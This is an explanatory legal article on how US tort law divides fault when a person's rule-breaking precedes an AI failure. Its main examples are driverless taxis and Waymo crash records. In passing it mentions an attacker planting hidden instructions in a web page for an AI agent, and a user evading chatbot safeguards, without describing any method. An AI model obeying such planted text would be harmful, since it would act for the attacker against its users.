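# Dividing fault when a person's rule-breaking triggers an AI failure

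## How the law divides a loss among several people at fault

Tort law determines when a person or company that causes harm must pay the victim. Cases involving artificial intelligence (AI) are often complicated because a person broke a rule before the AI system failed. For example, a motorist may have hit a stopped robotaxi, a car owner may have stopped watching the road, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page that an AI agent later read. A court must then decide how much of the loss each party bears, and American states use different rules that produce very different sums on identical facts.

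In a hypothetical case, a motorist runs a red light and cuts across the path of a driverless taxi that has the green. The taxi's software detects the car too late, and the taxi swerves instead of braking and hits a woman who has stepped into the road against the pedestrian signal. The company behind the taxi had seen the same slow reaction in testing and released the software anyway. The woman's loss is $100,000. A jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to her, 30% to the company and 50% to the motorist. These percentages are their fault shares.

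Most of the events in the invented case have happened. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes a crash in San Francisco on 3 November 2023. The fleeing car struck a driverless Waymo taxi and a second car, both of which had entered the intersection on green, and then hit pedestrians standing on the sidewalk. The account includes no error by the Waymo, but the invented case adds one.

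### What the victim has to prove

The usual claim after a crash is negligence, which means carelessness that harms someone else. Lawyers break it into four or five elements, according to an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The five are duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage. The victim must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Proving a duty of care is rarely the obstacle when the injury is physical. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, so the taxi company owes it to the pedestrian even though she never signed up for the service. Another Lawfare article applies this rule to the developers of the most advanced AI models.

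Breach is the failure to take that care. To assess it, courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the Restatement's main factors, which are the likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. For the taxi company, a court would weigh the danger of reacting late to a red-light runner against the burden of repairing the software or delaying its release. The company's own test records would probably be the most damaging evidence against it.

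A breach is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The conduct of several parties can meet this test at once. The woman would not have been hurt if the motorist had stopped, if the taxi had braked in time, or if she had not stepped out. Because the test does not single out one party, the law needs rules for dividing the loss.

Legal cause, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause, requires a close enough connection between the breach and the injury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study with mock jurors, simplified this test to foreseeability for its participants. To contest legal cause, a company may argue that the motorist's violation was a superseding cause, a later wrong that ends the company's responsibility. Finally, damage is the actual loss, here the $100,000.

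Violating a traffic law can largely establish breach, under a doctrine called negligence per se. *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a model jury instruction, rests on four conditions: someone violated a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation caused the injury; the injury came from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent; and the injured person belonged to the group the law was meant to protect. Juries normally decide the first two conditions and judges the last two. A motorist who runs a red light and injures someone in the crossing easily meets all four. Driving with a lapsed registration also breaks a law, but that law wasn't written to prevent collisions, so the violation would not be evidence of careless driving.

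A driver can rebut the presumption by showing that she did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done in the circumstances. The model instruction leaves a blank for the name of the plaintiff or the defendant, so the presumption can also apply to the pedestrian who crossed against the signal. But in California, "compliance with the law does not prove the absence of negligence", so the taxi's green light does not show that the taxi company took care.

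A car crash case with no AI involved gives an idea of how much the presumption of negligence can matter. In the California Court of Appeal's *Drury v. Ryan* (2025), Kathy Ryan had turned left across three oncoming lanes after drivers in the first two waved her through, and Trisha Drury, driving in the third, hit the rear of Ryan's car. Ryan said she had turned at five to seven miles per hour. Her own expert estimated about 20, which she could not have reached if she had stopped to check the third lane. The trial judge read the jury the statute on yielding but refused to add that breaking it raises a presumption of negligence, which would have counted against Ryan even though Drury's car hit hers. The jury found Ryan not negligent. The appeal court ordered a new trial because jurors who hear a statute but not the legal effect of breaking it have an incomplete understanding of the law.

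Negligence per se does not set a percentage of fault. After finding the motorist negligent, the jury must still consider the company's carelessness and decide whether the motorist's share of the fault is, say, 50% or 95%.

The woman could also bring a product-defect claim, which concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, as negligence does. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's advisory, sorts the possible defects in a self-driving car into the three traditional kinds. Software that fails to predict how pedestrians behave would be a design defect, a faulty sensor a manufacturing defect, and poor disclosure of the conditions in which the system can drive a failure to warn. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* gives the Restatement's definition of a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the product's own design. A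 victim who proves one need not prove that anybody was careless, a rule lawyers call strict liability. Design claims are closer to negligence, since judging a design usually means asking whether a safer one was feasible at a tolerable cost. The slow reaction in the taxi case was present in every copy of the software, so the woman would have to claim a design defect.

### Who answers for the AI system

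None of the 30% can fall on the taxi itself, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone, though some of their mock jurors wanted to blame it. Courts must trace its conduct to a human or a company, which may be the developer that built the system, the deployer that offers it to others, the owner of the machine it runs on, or the user who operates it.

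Several states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws from Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy records a Tennessee law of April 2026 that excludes artificial intelligence from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Regulatory Review essay argues that such laws permanently settle a scientific question about machine consciousness, with no date for review. That may be a fair objection, but the laws mostly confirm what tort law already required when dividing losses.

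California has dealt with traffic violations in the same spirit. Under a law in force since 1 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig describe it, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator when a car breaks a traffic rule with its automated driving system engaged. (An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human needed to supervise; a driver-assistance system needs one.)

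More than one company may be at fault for an AI failure. With a driverless taxi, these could include a carmaker, a separate supplier of the driving software and a remote operator. Nguyen and colleagues expect the developer and deployer of a generative AI system to divide their shares by contract, either before the harm or during settlement, which seems realistic for large firms. The worked example treats everyone on the AI side as a single company.

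How the loss is divided depends heavily on whether the person who broke the rule is the victim, the user or an outsider. The pedestrian is a victim, so her violation counts against her claim, and in some states it bars the claim entirely. The motorist and an attacker who plants text for an AI agent to read are both outsiders, people with no part in running the AI system. An outsider's violation adds a second defendant, who often has no money or has disappeared, and does not count against the victim's claim.

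Users are harder to classify because they can be either victims or defendants, depending on who gets hurt. The owner of a car with driver assistance might look at a phone instead of the road. If the car hits a wall and the owner is hurt, the owner is a victim suing the manufacturer, and the inattention reduces the claim. If the car hits a cyclist, the owner becomes a defendant alongside the manufacturer. A chatbot user who evades the system's safeguards can also end up in either role.

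### When the victim shares the fault

The oldest rule is contributory negligence, under which a victim who was at fault at all recovers nothing. American courts took it from English common law in the nineteenth century. The pedestrian, who was 20% at fault, would collect nothing from the company or the motorist, even though they were responsible for the other 80%.

Few places still apply contributory negligence. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart last updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. A 2016 act exempted pedestrians and cyclists in the District, so the woman would keep her claim in Washington but lose it a few miles away in Virginia. Indiana has abandoned the rule except for claims against government bodies, so a passenger hurt on a city-run driverless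 bus there would still face it.

Every other state except South Dakota now applies comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. Arkansas began the modern shift in 1955, and most states followed from the 1970s. The pedestrian, who was 20% at fault, may recover $80,000 of her $100,000 loss. The pure form of the rule applies at any fault share, so a victim who was 99% at fault still recovers 1%. Under the modified form, a victim whose fault is at or above a set threshold recovers nothing. The pedestrian's 20% is well below any such threshold, so she may recover $80,000 under either form.

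Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count ten states with the pure form, among them California, Arizona and Washington, and 35 with the modified form. Ten of the 35 bar victims from recovering once they are 50% at fault. The other 25 set the bar at 51%, so a victim exactly half to blame can still recover. South Dakota has its own system and compensates only victims whose negligence was slight. Some states apply these schemes to negligence claims but not to product cases, so the same victim's compensation may be calculated differently on a defect claim.

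### When one defendant cannot pay

The $80,000 is the total the pedestrian may recover. How much of it she can get from the company is a separate question, and an urgent one if the motorist is uninsured or was never caught.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own fault share. The company owes $30,000, and she must pursue the motorist for the other $50,000. If he cannot pay, she bears that loss herself. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole recoverable sum from any defendant at fault, however small its share, so the company owes her up to $80,000. In an extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, also with a $100,000 loss, a victim who is 1% at fault can collect $99,000 from a defendant who is also 1% at fault, when a poorer defendant is responsible for the other 98%.

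Many states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. The company's 30% share is below that threshold, so it would again owe $30,000. The table shows what the pedestrian can collect from the company alone when the pedestrian is 20% at fault, the company 30% and the motorist 50%.

| Rule on the victim's own fault | Several liability | Joint and several, with a 50% or 51% threshold | Joint and several liability |
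|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $30,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence | $30,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, 2018, updated June 2026) lists seven states that apply pure joint and several liability, 29 that apply a modified version and 14 that apply several liability. All four contributory-negligence states are among the seven. In Virginia, one of those four, the pedestrian could collect the full $100,000 from the taxi company if she had crossed with the signal and the jury had found her blameless, but she would collect nothing if it had found her 1% at fault.

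A company that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the other wrongdoer through a claim called contribution. After paying $80,000, the taxi company could claim $50,000 from the motorist. If he paid, the company would bear $30,000, the same amount as under several liability. Joint and several liability therefore costs the company more mainly when the other wrongdoer is insolvent or missing. Alabama, with narrow exceptions, does not allow contribution between wrongdoers.

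Procedural deadlines can also make it harder to divide a loss. In New York suits begun after 18 April 2026, a defendant has 90 days from its answer to bring another wrongdoer into the case, unless a court allows more, and then 20 days to serve the papers. Ferstendig (2026), in *New York State Law Digest*, thinks the 20-day limit is especially awkward when the missing party is an individual. A hit-and-run driver or an anonymous hacker would be even harder to serve.

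### When the victim is mostly at fault

In a variation with no motorist, the pedestrian runs out against the signal, the taxi reacts late, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to her and 40% to the company. She collects $40,000 of her $100,000 loss under pure comparative negligence, but nothing under the modified rule, wherever the state sets its bar. Joint and several liability makes no difference here because there is only one defendant.

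Robotaxi companies already operate under both rules. Arizona applies the pure rule and Florida the modified one, so the same accident would cost the company $40,000 in Phoenix and nothing in Miami. Under Michigan's intermediate rule, a victim who is mostly at fault loses compensation for pain and suffering but keeps a reduced claim for economic losses such as medical bills.

In Wisconsin, which has a 51% bar, a victim with a $100,000 loss collects $50,000 at 50% fault and nothing at 51%. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). She also gives the argument for a bar, which is that at some point people are responsible for their own harm. But fault shares are rough judgments, and juries probably can't tell 50% from 51%.

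Legislatures have nonetheless been moving toward barring recovery by victims who are mostly at fault. Florida abandoned pure comparative fault in March 2023, and Louisiana did so for accidents from 1 January 2026. New York has applied pure comparative fault since 1975 but now makes an exception for motor-vehicle injury suits begun on or after 26 May 2026, in which a victim more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing.

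The New York statute is unclear when there are several defendants. Ferstendig imagines a victim who is 35% at fault, one defendant who is 40% at fault and another who is 25% at fault. The victim is less to blame than the two defendants together and should recover from both. But the statute can also be read as comparing the victim with each defendant separately, in which case the defendant at 25% pays nothing. If that defendant were an AI company and the other a reckless motorist, the company would pay nothing because the motorist's large share of the blame left the company with a smaller share than the victim.

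## Causing a crash and failing to avoid one: what driverless-car records show

Before a jury can divide fault, it needs to know what each party did. Driverless cars offer unusually good evidence on this. Since 2021, companies that run them on American roads have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In most of the reported crashes, someone else ran into the automated car. Whether that person was at fault depends on which meaning of "at fault" is used, and the reports are better evidence on some meanings than on others.

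### Four meanings of "at fault"

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard on an open road because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a van following too closely runs into it. The van is the striking vehicle, the one that ran into the other, and investigators can usually tell this from the damage. It takes more judgment to identify the primary contributor, the vehicle whose behaviour did most to cause the crash. Many people would name the robotaxi, since it had no reason to brake.

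Breaking a traffic rule is a separate matter. The van driver broke one by following too closely, and the robotaxi may have too, depending on the local law about sudden stops. A court decides legal liability by considering duty, breach, causation and damage, and in this example it might well divide liability between the van driver and the robotaxi company.

None of these labels shows whether a vehicle could have avoided a crash that someone else started. In the hypothetical driverless-taxi case, the motorist started the crash by running a red light, but the jury still assigned 30% of the fault to the taxi company because its software reacted too slowly.

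### The presumption against the rear driver

A driver who runs into the car ahead is usually at a disadvantage in a lawsuit. Florida law presumes that the rear driver's negligence was the sole cause of the crash, because people in the front car seldom see why the driver behind failed to stop. The Florida Supreme Court's *Birge v. Charron* (2012) gives the example of a couple who had been sitting in halted traffic for two or three minutes when a taxi hit them. The trial judge ruled against them because they had no evidence of what the taxi driver had done wrong, but an appeal court used the presumption to reverse that ruling.

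Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle that flipped over as its driver tried to avoid hitting the back of Warren Birge's car. Some evidence suggested that Birge was driving 35 miles per hour on a clear road when he slammed on his brakes for no reason. Other evidence suggested that the motorcycle was following too closely and that Birge had merely slowed for a merging vehicle. The trial judge ruled for Birge without a jury, reasoning that Charron could not overcome the presumption against the motorcyclist.

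The Florida Supreme Court disagreed. If the evidence could lead a jury to find the front driver negligent, the presumption disappears and the jury divides the fault in the ordinary way. Jurors may still infer that the rear driver was careless, but they don't have to. Another Florida appeal court had required rear drivers to prove that they were completely free of negligence before they could claim anything. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because it would have brought back contributory negligence for one type of crash.

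A sudden stop helps the rear driver more if it was also unexpected. In a 2000 case, a front driver argued that her stop had been merely sudden, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right not to decide the point in her favour. An appeal court had held in 1991 that an abrupt stop alone was not enough to overcome the presumption, and the Florida Supreme Court considered that ruling in 2001 in *Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales*.

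A 2011 appeal involved a crash more like those robotaxis have. A driver stopped suddenly at an intersection to avoid a car that had run a red light, and the driver behind ran into her. The jury found the rear driver not at fault. *The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*, a note by the law firm RumbergerKirk, explains that the appeal court held the judge should have ruled against the rear driver, because drivers should always expect a stop at an intersection. A robotaxi hit from behind after braking for a red-light runner would therefore be in a strong position in Florida, but its position would be much weaker if it had braked for a shadow on an open road.

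Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault in the shadow example to the van driver and 40% to the robotaxi company. Like the pedestrian who was mostly at fault, the van driver would keep a reduced claim in Arizona and lose it in Florida. But a blameless passenger in the van could collect 40% of her loss from the company even in Florida, where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. The company can therefore owe money even though its car was not the striking vehicle and the other driver was more to blame.

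An unlawful stop can also give a jury evidence of the front driver's negligence. In California it may raise the presumption of negligence per se if the law against stopping was meant to prevent this kind of crash. A ban on stopping on a freeway probably was, but one that keeps a busy kerb clear for traffic might not have been. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Understanding AI, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith discusses a Waymo that another vehicle hit in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. He suggests asking either whether the stop was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" The second question favours robotaxis more, since human taxi drivers often stop where they shouldn't.

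### Who runs into whom

The most careful count comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and read the written account of each one. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crash involvements.

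The researchers then had to make these involvements comparable with human drivers' crashes. Around half of all crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), partly because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. But the companies had to report even scrapes. So the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each involvement to the police, leaving aside the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736, or 22%.

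Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver over the period and had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported. The researchers compared these crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas of Arizona, California and Texas, excluding freeways.

| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
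|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle ran into it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. That figure is based on only two crashes, but even the top of the interval is far below 1, so the difference is real. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into the back of a human-driven car. The interval for this comparison includes 1, so people may hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars.

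The study's best evidence on fault covers every company. In the 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in three (about 6%) and was the likely primary contributor in seven (13%). So in at least four crashes, the automated vehicle was hit from behind but the researchers still considered it the likely primary contributor. Anyone who blamed only the striking vehicle would have cleared the automated vehicle in all of these, though four is a small number and the researchers' judgments were subjective.

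An automated vehicle can also do the striking without being the likely primary contributor to the crash. Among 19 angle crashes, it did the striking in six but was the likely primary contributor in only three. A car may cause a crash by pulling out in front of a robotaxi, which then hits it. The two totals across all 159 crashes hide these differences because they are almost identical, at 22 and 23.

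*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method called quasi-induced exposure to include companies that do not publish their mileage. The method assumes that whoever is in front in a rear-end crash is there more or less by chance, so the number of times a group's cars are in front gives a rough measure of how much the group drives. Dividing the number of times the group's cars hit the vehicle ahead by the number of times they were hit from behind shows how prone the group is to hitting the vehicle ahead. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car behind and one in front.

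In 2021–2024, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Jang counted only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Without the dominant operator, the ratio rose only to 0.143, but the interval widened to 0 to 0.45, so the result is much less certain for the smaller fleets.

The ratio would be misleadingly low if automated cars drove in a way that made people run into them, for example by braking abruptly. Jang looked for this by checking how often the automated cars were standing still at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% were, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. This is only partly reassuring, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit. The IIHS comparison is a better check. It uses miles driven, so abrupt braking could not have produced its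 91% difference.

### Crashes that other drivers start

Waymo's own more recent figures cover over five times as much driving. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction varied widely by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169.

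A rough calculation suggests why. In rear-end crashes between two human drivers, the average driver is the one behind half the time. A car that never ran into anyone, but couldn't stop others from running into it, would therefore have about half the usual number of front-to-rear crashes. Half of 169 is about 85, close to Waymo's 88. If nearly all of the 88 were people rear-ending a Waymo, as the other records suggest, human drivers caused injuries by rear-ending Waymos at about the same rate as by rear-ending each other.

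By the same reasoning, a car that made no mistakes itself but failed to avoid any crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes would have had about 200 intersection crashes. Waymo's cars had 15, so they probably avoid most of the intersection crashes that other drivers' mistakes would otherwise cause. The calculation ignores pile-ups, and empty cars probably lower Waymo's count, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample, but empty cars could hardly explain such a large gap.

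Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the expected human total. Their share is larger because other types of crash have become rare, so it isn't evidence that Waymos attract rear-end crashes. The pattern goes back to the earliest road tests. Jang cites a 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues, which found that most of the crashes in California's reports from 2014 to 2017 involved a vehicle hitting the test car from behind, usually when the test car was stopped or nearly stopped.

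### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Totals like these leave out what happened in each crash. For the article that quotes Smith, a reporter at Understanding AI read Waymo's accounts of 78 driverless crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026.

| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 | 24 at a stop sign or light, 13 while the Waymo was moving, 6 while it yielded, 4 while it picked up or dropped off a passenger, 1 in a line of stopped cars |
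| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 | Includes 2 at a pick-up or drop-off, 2 sideswipes on narrow streets and 1 apparently deliberate collision |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 | 3 side impacts at intersections, 3 left turns across its path, 4 vehicles that crossed into its lane, 2 that followed a collision between other vehicles |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 | Includes a crash between two vehicles after a Waymo stopped on a freeway |
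| Mixed or unclear | 4 | Includes a child hit near a school and a teenager who got out of a moving Waymo |

The 24 crashes at stop signs and lights are the easiest to judge. A court would put most or all of the fault on a driver who ran into a car waiting at a red light. Some of the other crashes in the top row are less clear. In one, the Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In another, the Waymo started to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why. In Florida, evidence that either car had stopped for no good reason could remove the presumption that the driver behind was at fault.

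In two of the mixed cases, the Waymo's stopping or braking may have been the problem. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who entered against a red light and hit the side of the car. Most people would probably call the cyclist the primary contributor, but the crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and the vehicle behind ran into the Waymo.

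An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 serious crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 and had similar results. The reviewer counted 41 that involved a driving mistake and blamed 37 of those mostly or completely on other drivers. In the crash that was hardest to judge, a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars ran into the Waymo and each other. Waymo's account did not give enough information to tell whether its software should have detected the cat sooner and stopped more gently.

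Understanding AI concludes that when Waymos made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A car that stops badly is unlikely to hit anything, so anyone who assigns blame by counting striking vehicles will nearly always blame someone else. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the badly stopped car, because police databases do not list vehicles that had no contact. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures therefore exclude any crash that a Waymo causes without contact.

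### What liability claims add

Waymo does not publish who was at fault in its crashes, saying that fault is "a legal determination", and instead refers readers to studies of insurance claims. Liability insurance covers harm the insured party is legally responsible for, so claims reflect legal fault more closely than crash counts do.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against the company with claims against human drivers. An early study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Some of that difference might come from comparing new robotaxis with older cars, but Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% even against cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which often have automatic emergency braking and other safety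 technology.

These percentages are based on few claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) lists nine property claims and two injury claims over the 25.3 million miles, or about 0.4 claims per million miles. It also counts 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. The periods differ, and many of the reported crashes did little damage, but the gap suggests that most crashes involving a Waymo never lead to a liability claim against the company.

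Claims are also imperfect evidence of responsibility, because somebody has to make them. A driver who rear-ends a Waymo may assume he has no case, especially if he knows that the rear driver is presumed to be at fault. If the Waymo braked for no reason, the best proof would be in the company's sensor recordings, which he may never see. Some of the difference in claims could therefore reflect what people believe about rear-end crashes instead of who was responsible for them. But the same presumption applies when one human driver rear-ends another, so this probably explains only a small part of a gap of around 90%.

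### Who writes the reports

The IIHS researchers and Understanding AI relied on accounts written by the companies, which have an obvious interest in how those accounts read. Jang's November 2026 study tested how much this matters. Jang gave each account to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked whether the automated vehicle had done the striking. Jang instructed the model to judge by the geometry of the contact and ignore who was careless. Jang then compared the model's answers with a part of the federal form that the model had not seen, where companies record which areas of the vehicles touched.

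In 26 crashes, the contact data identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Using the model's classifications instead would have lowered the automated vehicles' share of striking from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes the difference to the model's drift towards the company's version of events. Jang therefore calculated the 0.121 ratio from the contact data, which avoids this problem, although the companies fill in that part of the form too.

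Twenty-six crashes is a small test, and people may read such accounts more sceptically than the model did. But the model's errors favoured the companies, and IIHS researchers worked from the same kind of text. If they missed crashes in which a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead as often as the model missed striking crashes, the true number would be about seven instead of two. Waymo's rate would still be only about a third of the human rate, so the main finding would hold. Judgments about the primary contributor are more vulnerable, because they depend on details such as why the car braked, and contact data cannot correct a misleading account of that.

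The accounts are also incomplete. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the written account did not mention one and the model rated the crash as too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Understanding AI could not assess Tesla's robotaxis because Tesla redacts its crash descriptions. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had to sign a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 after it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

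Most of the evidence that driverless cars rarely cause crashes is therefore about Waymo, which discloses more than the other companies. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to other companies, or even to cities that Waymo has yet to enter. If another company were sued over a crash, its lawyers could not fairly use Waymo's record to suggest that the human driver was probably to blame.

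### Whether the automated car could have avoided the crash

A jury couldn't tell from counts of rear-end crashes whether the car in front could have avoided them. It would want to know how hard that car braked, what it braked for, how close the vehicle behind was and whether there was a safer place to stop. The public reports seldom contain all of this. A car waiting at a red light with traffic on every side has few options. But in some of the 13 crashes in which a vehicle ran into the back of a moving Waymo, smoother braking might have given the other driver enough time to react.

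A low crash rate does not settle the question either, because a car can crash much less often than the average human driver and still handle a particular situation badly. That average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. For some of its research, Waymo uses a stricter comparison, a simulated driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the source of danger. This is closer to the careful person courts use as the standard for negligence.

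Waymo has also tested more directly whether crashes can be avoided, by simulating real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations of crashes in one suburb, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. But the results support the inference from the intersection figures that a well-designed automated car can prevent many crashes that someone else starts.

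Either side could use that result in court. The company could argue that a car able to avoid four out of five such crashes is more careful than any human, and that the fifth was probably unavoidable. The victim could answer that software with such a record should normally have avoided this crash too, and that the company should explain why the software did not.

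## What care is owed to people who break the rules

A driverless taxi that avoids most crashes other people start will still fail to avoid some. Whether such a failure breaches the duty of care depends on how much a driver must do to guard against other people's violations. Courts begin with two conflicting ideas. Road users may rely on others to obey the rules, because traffic would hardly move if every driver had to be ready for anything. But a careful driver knows that people jaywalk and run red lights, and allows for it.

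### Relying on others to obey the rules

German law calls this reliance the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). A driver who follows the rules may assume that others will too, and so need not slow down at every green light in case a car on the side street fails to stop. Drivers lose this protection if they are breaking a relevant rule themselves, or if they can see that someone else is about to break one. They must also expect violations that are common in their situation.

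Germany makes its strictest exception for children, older people and people who need help. The road traffic code requires drivers to rule out any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The duty applies only if the driver had some sign that one of them was nearby, such as a ball rolling into the road. A driver who then carries on at the speed limit may be at fault, even if the child who runs after the ball had no right to be there.

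Common-law courts reach similar results with less structure. Under California's model jury instructions, people may expect others to take care and obey the law, unless they know or should know otherwise. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a bus hit a woman who was using a pedestrian crossing against the lights. A stationary taxi had hidden her from the driver. She won in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Uthwatt said that drivers need not anticipate "folly in all its forms", but may not ignore the forms that experience shows are common.

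In the hypothetical driverless-taxi case, the company can fairly say that its taxi was entitled to enter the junction on green. But once the other car's speed shows that its driver is not going to stop, the taxi has to react as a careful driver would. The jury blamed the company for the taxi's late reaction.

A large fleet also has far more experience than any one driver. Someone who drives past a bus stop a few times a year may never have seen anyone dash across the road there. Waymo can search its cars' recordings for places where people habitually cross, so it would have trouble arguing that a common violation took it by surprise.

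### Last clear chance

In the English case *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public road with its front feet tied together, and a wagon ran over it. His carelessness would normally have barred his claim, but he won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. This reasoning became the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a negligent victim can still recover damages if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm.

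A victim who relies on the doctrine has to prove four things:

1. She had carelessly got into danger and could no longer get out of it.
2. The defendant knew about the danger or, in many states, should have known.
3. The defendant still had the time and the means to avoid the harm.
4. The defendant carelessly failed to do so.

She then recovers in full despite her carelessness. Courts are stricter with a victim who could have saved herself by looking up. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, she must show that the defendant actually knew where she was and had reason to realise that she was not paying attention.

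Comparative negligence removed most of the need for the last clear chance doctrine, and most states that adopted comparative negligence now leave the matter to the jury when it divides fault. The four states that still apply contributory negligence and the District of Columbia have all kept the doctrine, though their versions differ. Alabama requires that the defendant actually knew of the victim's danger, while North Carolina requires only that the defendant should have discovered it. The District's 2016 act for pedestrians and cyclists expressly preserves the doctrine.

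In Virginia, the pedestrian who was 60% at fault for her $100,000 loss would normally collect nothing, but she would collect the full amount if the taxi company had the last clear chance to avoid the accident.

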